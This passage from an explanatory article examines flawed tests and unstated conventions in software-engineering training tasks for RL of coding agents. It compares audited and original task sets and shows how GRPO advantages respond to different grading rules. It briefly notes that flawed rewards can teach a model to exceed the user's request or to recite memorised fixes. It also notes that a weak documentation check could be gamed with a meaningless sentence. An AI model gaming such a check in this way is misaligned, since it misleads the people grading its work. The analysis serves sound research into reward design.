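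The issue gives neither sentence of the required warning, so the model had probably seen pandas's later code in its training data. Reinforcing those two patches makes the model more likely to recite text a project has already published, which doesn't help with a private project or a bug nobody has fixed yet.

The model attempted moto-5137, the pagination task, in five groups of eight. In four groups every patch scored 0, so the model could learn nothing from them. In the fifth, the one patch that also paginated the function the user hadn't mentioned had an advantage of +0.875, while the other seven had −0.125. The model could therefore learn only one thing from its 40 attempts, which was to do more than the user had requested.

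### What a pass-rate filter misses

Builders often remove tasks that a model never solves, partly because such tasks look too hard to learn from. This also removes many unfair tests, but most of those had little effect on training.

Of the 512 original SWE-Gym tasks that Zhang and colleagues used for training, 142 had tests that reject correct patches and that the audit could not repair. The model had never solved 57 of these before training. Those 57 made up 11.1% of the GRPO groups but only 0.9% of the groups with mixed rewards, so they mainly wasted computing time. The other 85, which the model sometimes solved, made up 19.5% of the mixed groups, or 12.2% counting only faults that both audit models confirmed.

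A filter that drops never-solved tasks would remove 40% of the flawed tasks but only 4% of the mixed groups they produced. When a model passes two of eight attempts, the pass rate is the same whether the other six patches had bugs or merely used different words.

Only some mixed groups from flawed tasks penalise a good patch. After the researchers disabled the unfair assertions in 20 of the sometimes-solved tasks, at least one previously failed patch passed in 26 of the 49 mixed groups.

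### Training on audited tasks

To test whether these errors matter, Zhang and colleagues trained the same model on different sets of 512 tasks. The original set came from SWE-Gym, with its statements and tests unchanged. The audited set came from SWE-Gym-Verified, the 1,087 tasks they released after the audit. Both sets had 77 tasks that the model had never solved before training and 435 that it had sometimes solved. For a filtered set, they replaced the original set's 77 never-solved tasks with more that the model sometimes solved.

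They trained on each set three times with different random seeds. Each run had 80 updates, each using eight attempts at each of 16 tasks, so each task came up two or three times. They saved the model every ten updates and used 100 separate tasks to choose which version to evaluate. They measured how often that version solved tasks from two benchmarks that shared no repositories with the training data.

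| Training set | SWE-bench Verified, 397 tasks | SWE-Bench Pro V2, 638 tasks | Average gain over the untrained model, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.2% | 53.8% | |
| Original | 60.2% | 53.5% | 1.4 |
| Filtered | 61.3% | 51.4% | 0.9 |
| Audited | 62.6% | 56.2% | 3.9 |

The audited set beat the original set by 2.4 points on SWE-bench Verified and 2.7 on SWE-Bench Pro V2. These differences are uncertain because each set had only three runs, and on each benchmark the worst audited run scored below the best original run. But when the researchers averaged the two benchmarks, every audited run gained more than every original run, with gains of 2.8, 4.0 and 5.1 points compared with 0.4, 1.5 and 2.3.

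The filtered set's result depends heavily on one poor run. Without that run, its average gain would be 2.3 points instead of 0.9, which is more than the original set's gain but less than the audited set's.

The gap between models trained on the original and audited sets opened late in training. On the 100 tasks used for choosing versions, models trained on the original set peaked at 52.5% after 30 updates and fell to 48.0% by the end, while models trained on the audited set finished at 53.0%. The main comparison does not reflect this late decline because the researchers evaluated each run's best version.

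That decline would make sense if unfair rewards gradually taught the model bad habits. Another possible explanation is that the audited set helped by supplying more hard tasks that the model could learn from. A correct patch could pass the tests for the never-solved tasks in the audited set, and those tasks produced 6.9% of its mixed groups, compared with 2.6% for the never-solved tasks in the original set. The runs can't separate these two effects. Mixed groups alone don't explain the gain, because the filtered set had the largest share of them.

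### Both training sets left conventions unstated

The experiment supports checking tests for unfair requirements, but it doesn't address whether task builders should state conventions. Zhang and colleagues treated a requirement as fair if the repository settled it, so the audited tasks could still grade conventions that their statements didn't mention.

Missing details were rarely added to task statements, even when they were idiosyncratic. Only 42 of the 512 audited tasks had a repaired statement. The two sets differed mainly because the audit removed flawed tasks and others took their place. The audit removed 156 of the 198 tasks found only in the original set. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge they don't know whether repairing a task is better than removing it.

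The benchmarks also limit what the experiment can show about conventions. Dan and colleagues wrote SWE-Bench Pro V2's instructions to include the behaviour that its tests check, so a model that had become better at finding unstated conventions would have little chance to show it there. SWE-bench Verified leaves more unstated, but a higher overall score doesn't show which tasks the model solved by finding a convention.

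### When to rewrite an issue and when to discard the task

Liu and colleagues, working at the same time as Zhang and colleagues, audited a much larger pool. They started with 21,099 tasks from three collections, of which 17,861 passed the usual admission check. An agent running Qwen3.8-27B then examined each remaining task, asking three questions in order:

1. Does the reference patch fix the issue?
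2. Do the tests grade what the issue asks for?
3. Does the issue state what the tests demand?

To answer the second question, the agent wrote patches and ran the tests on them. Some patches were plausible but wrong, and others were correct but built differently from the reference patch. If a wrong patch passed the tests or a correct one failed, Liu and colleagues discarded the task. They rewrote the issue only if the answers to the first two questions were both yes.

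The order matters because almost any narrow test can look fair once its requirements are added to the issue. In a task from Azure's Linux agent, a program that manages virtual machines, a user reported that the help text omitted an option. The test checks that the function `usage()` returns the text, as it does in the reference patch. A patch that added the option but still printed the text instead of returning it, as the old code did, scored 0.

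Liu and colleagues discarded this task instead of adding a sentence to the issue telling the agent to make `usage()` return a string. They argue that writing the reference patch's implementation into an issue turns a request to fix a bug into a request to copy one solution. Someone who favours stating every requirement could reasonably disagree, since the extra sentence would reveal little about how to add the missing option. But an agent trained on the amended task would still learn to meet a demand that the user never made.

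Liu and colleagues kept 7,500 tasks, 1,233 of them with rewritten issues, and rejected another 3,143 because the tests were too restrictive. They checked whether each rewrite left out part of the original issue, and only two failed. Zhang and colleagues' repairs failed far more often, but those also had to pass a separate review for leaks. Liu and colleagues had no second model review the rewrites, so more of them may reveal part of the solution.

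They then trained a four-billion-parameter model, Qwen3.5-4B, on the 7,500 accepted tasks and, separately, on 7,500 others. The model trained on the accepted tasks did better on SWE-bench Verified at all five checkpoints they compared.

However, about 91% of the comparison set were tasks the audit had rejected. The audit accepted 42% of the tasks it examined, so an ordinary unaudited sample would contain fewer rejected tasks, and the advantage over it would probably be smaller. About half of the rejected tasks had tests that accepted wrong patches, so the result also combines the effects of loose and strict tests. Only 16% of the accepted tasks had rewritten issues, and each set had a single training run. The experiment therefore doesn't show how much the rewriting helped.

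Another of their runs suggests that much of the improvement doesn't depend on repairing tasks. They trained the four-billion-parameter model on 3,606 tasks from one collection, R2E-Gym, with the original issues and tests, and its score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 47.4% to 62.0%. Training on the accepted tasks from all three collections brought it to 65.0%. Both trained models scored 38.3% on the original version of SWE-Bench Pro. The two runs also used slightly different training settings, so the three-point difference can't be attributed to the audit alone.

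Liu and colleagues also made loose tests stricter on 4,889 tasks, then trained one model on those tasks with the old tests and another with the new ones. The model trained with the stricter tests scored 59.1% on SWE-bench Verified after 200 updates, while the other's best score through 350 updates was 55.5%. Each new check had to follow from the issue or the repository's established public behaviour, and the instructions ruled out checks of private helpers or the reference patch's wording. Tests can therefore be stricter without adding idiosyncratic requirements. The training gain comes from a single comparison, though, and Zhang and colleagues found no detectable benefit when they added tests to 143 of their tasks.

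### Four rules for unstated requirements

The projects that have published repaired tasks or new checks have used four main rules.

Dan and colleagues' rule in SWE-Bench Pro V2 is to state every tested behaviour, but not its implementation. They don't change a test to fit an instruction, because that would change what the benchmark measures. The best system they tested solved 99.4% of the repaired tasks. Clear instructions and reliable grading make a failure much easier to interpret, but a high score is no longer much evidence that an agent would have found a convention by itself.

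In SWE-Gym-Verified, Zhang and colleagues state only the requirements that the repository doesn't settle. When they repair a task, they add the missing detail, such as Moto's error message, and leave the agent to find the conventions it can infer. The agent still has a reason to read the repository, but the rule's fairness depends on the auditor's judgment.

**One rule is to grade conventions separately from function.** RepoNormBench (He et al.) does this, so a forgotten changelog entry doesn't make a working feature look broken. Its convention checks seem fairly reliable. They accepted compliant patches in all 1,010 trials and caught 302 of 341 deliberate violations. The 39 they missed were all patches with misleading documentation, because the documentation check only tests whether the documentation changed. An agent trained with that check as a reward could learn to add a meaningless sentence.

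**One rule is to discard a task if stating the requirement would reveal the solution.** Dan and colleagues removed tasks for this reason, as did Zhang and colleagues. The rule covers only requirements that a builder can't state safely, so the builder has to combine it with one of the other rules.

Liu and colleagues add missing behaviour to the task description if a user would notice it, and they reject tests that enforce the reference patch's design. Their third question refers only to the issue, so a requirement could still count as missing even if the repository makes it clear.

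### One task under each rule

Suppose a user of the weather library asks for a function that returns a day's rainfall at a station, in millimetres. The hidden tests can call the new function whatever its name. They make five checks, and the reference patch passes all of them.

| What the tests check | Evidence | State every tested behaviour | State only what the repository doesn't settle | Grade conventions separately |
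|---|---|---|---|---|
| The function returns the rainfall in millimetres | The issue asks for it | Already stated | Already stated | Functional score |
| It raises `StationOfflineError` if the station doesn't respond | Every similar function does, and the monthly report catches that error | Add to the statement | Leave unstated | Convention score |
| Its name starts with `get_` | The library's menu collects functions by that prefix | Add to the statement | Leave unstated | Convention score |
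| The error message is exactly "Station 12 offline" | Existing functions use three different wordings | Add to the statement | Add to the statement | Remove the check |
| The changelog has a new entry | The contribution guide requires one | Add to the statement | Leave unstated | Convention score |

None of these additions explains how to retrieve or calculate rainfall, so there is no need to discard the task.

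Moving the message check to a separate score would still penalise a good patch, because no convention supports the exact wording it requires. The builder could instead check that the message identifies the station, which the contribution guide requires.

Suppose the model makes eight attempts, and every attempt returns the right rainfall. In four, it reads the contribution guide and the neighbouring functions and follows every convention. In the other four, it does only what the statement says. If the original statement is used and an attempt must pass all five checks, even the careful attempts fail unless they happen to choose the right message.

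If the statement includes every tested behaviour, all eight attempts pass. Their advantages are all 0, so training on them doesn't make the model more likely to read the guide.

If the builder adds only the message, the four careful attempts earn 1 and the others earn 0. The average is 0.5, so the advantages are +0.5 and −0.5. Training then strongly favours the attempts in which the model read the repository.

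If conventions are graded separately under the earlier formula (0.8 for a working patch, plus 0.2 times the share of conventions it follows), the careful attempts earn 1.0 and the others earn 0.8, so their advantages are +0.1 and −0.1. Training still rewards looking for conventions, but much less strongly.

That difference disappears in versions of GRPO that divide by the standard deviation. The standard deviation is 0.5 when the rewards are 1 and 0, and 0.1 when they are 1.0 and 0.8, so the advantages become +1 and −1 in both cases. A builder who wants only a small penalty for missing conventions therefore has to check how the training method scales rewards.

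The rules also differ in how much harm an auditor's mistake can do. Suppose a function can appear in the menu either because it has the right prefix or because a configuration file lists it, and the auditor didn't notice the second way. A patch that names its function `rainfall` and adds it to the file works.

If the prefix isn't in the statement and all the checks are combined, this patch loses the whole reward. With separate grading, it fails one of three convention checks and loses about 0.07. If the statement does include the prefix requirement, the agent knows to use it, so the auditor's mistake doesn't reduce a good agent's reward. Stating every graded requirement is therefore the safest rule when the evidence is hard to judge, though it gives the agent the least reason to study the repository.

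If the tests also checked that the new function calls a private helper, `_read_gauge`, exactly once, stating that requirement would tell the agent how the reference patch gets its data. The user doesn't care how many times the function calls the helper. Dan and colleagues would discard the task, because they don't weaken tests to fit an instruction. Someone building training tasks could instead delete this sixth check and keep the other five.
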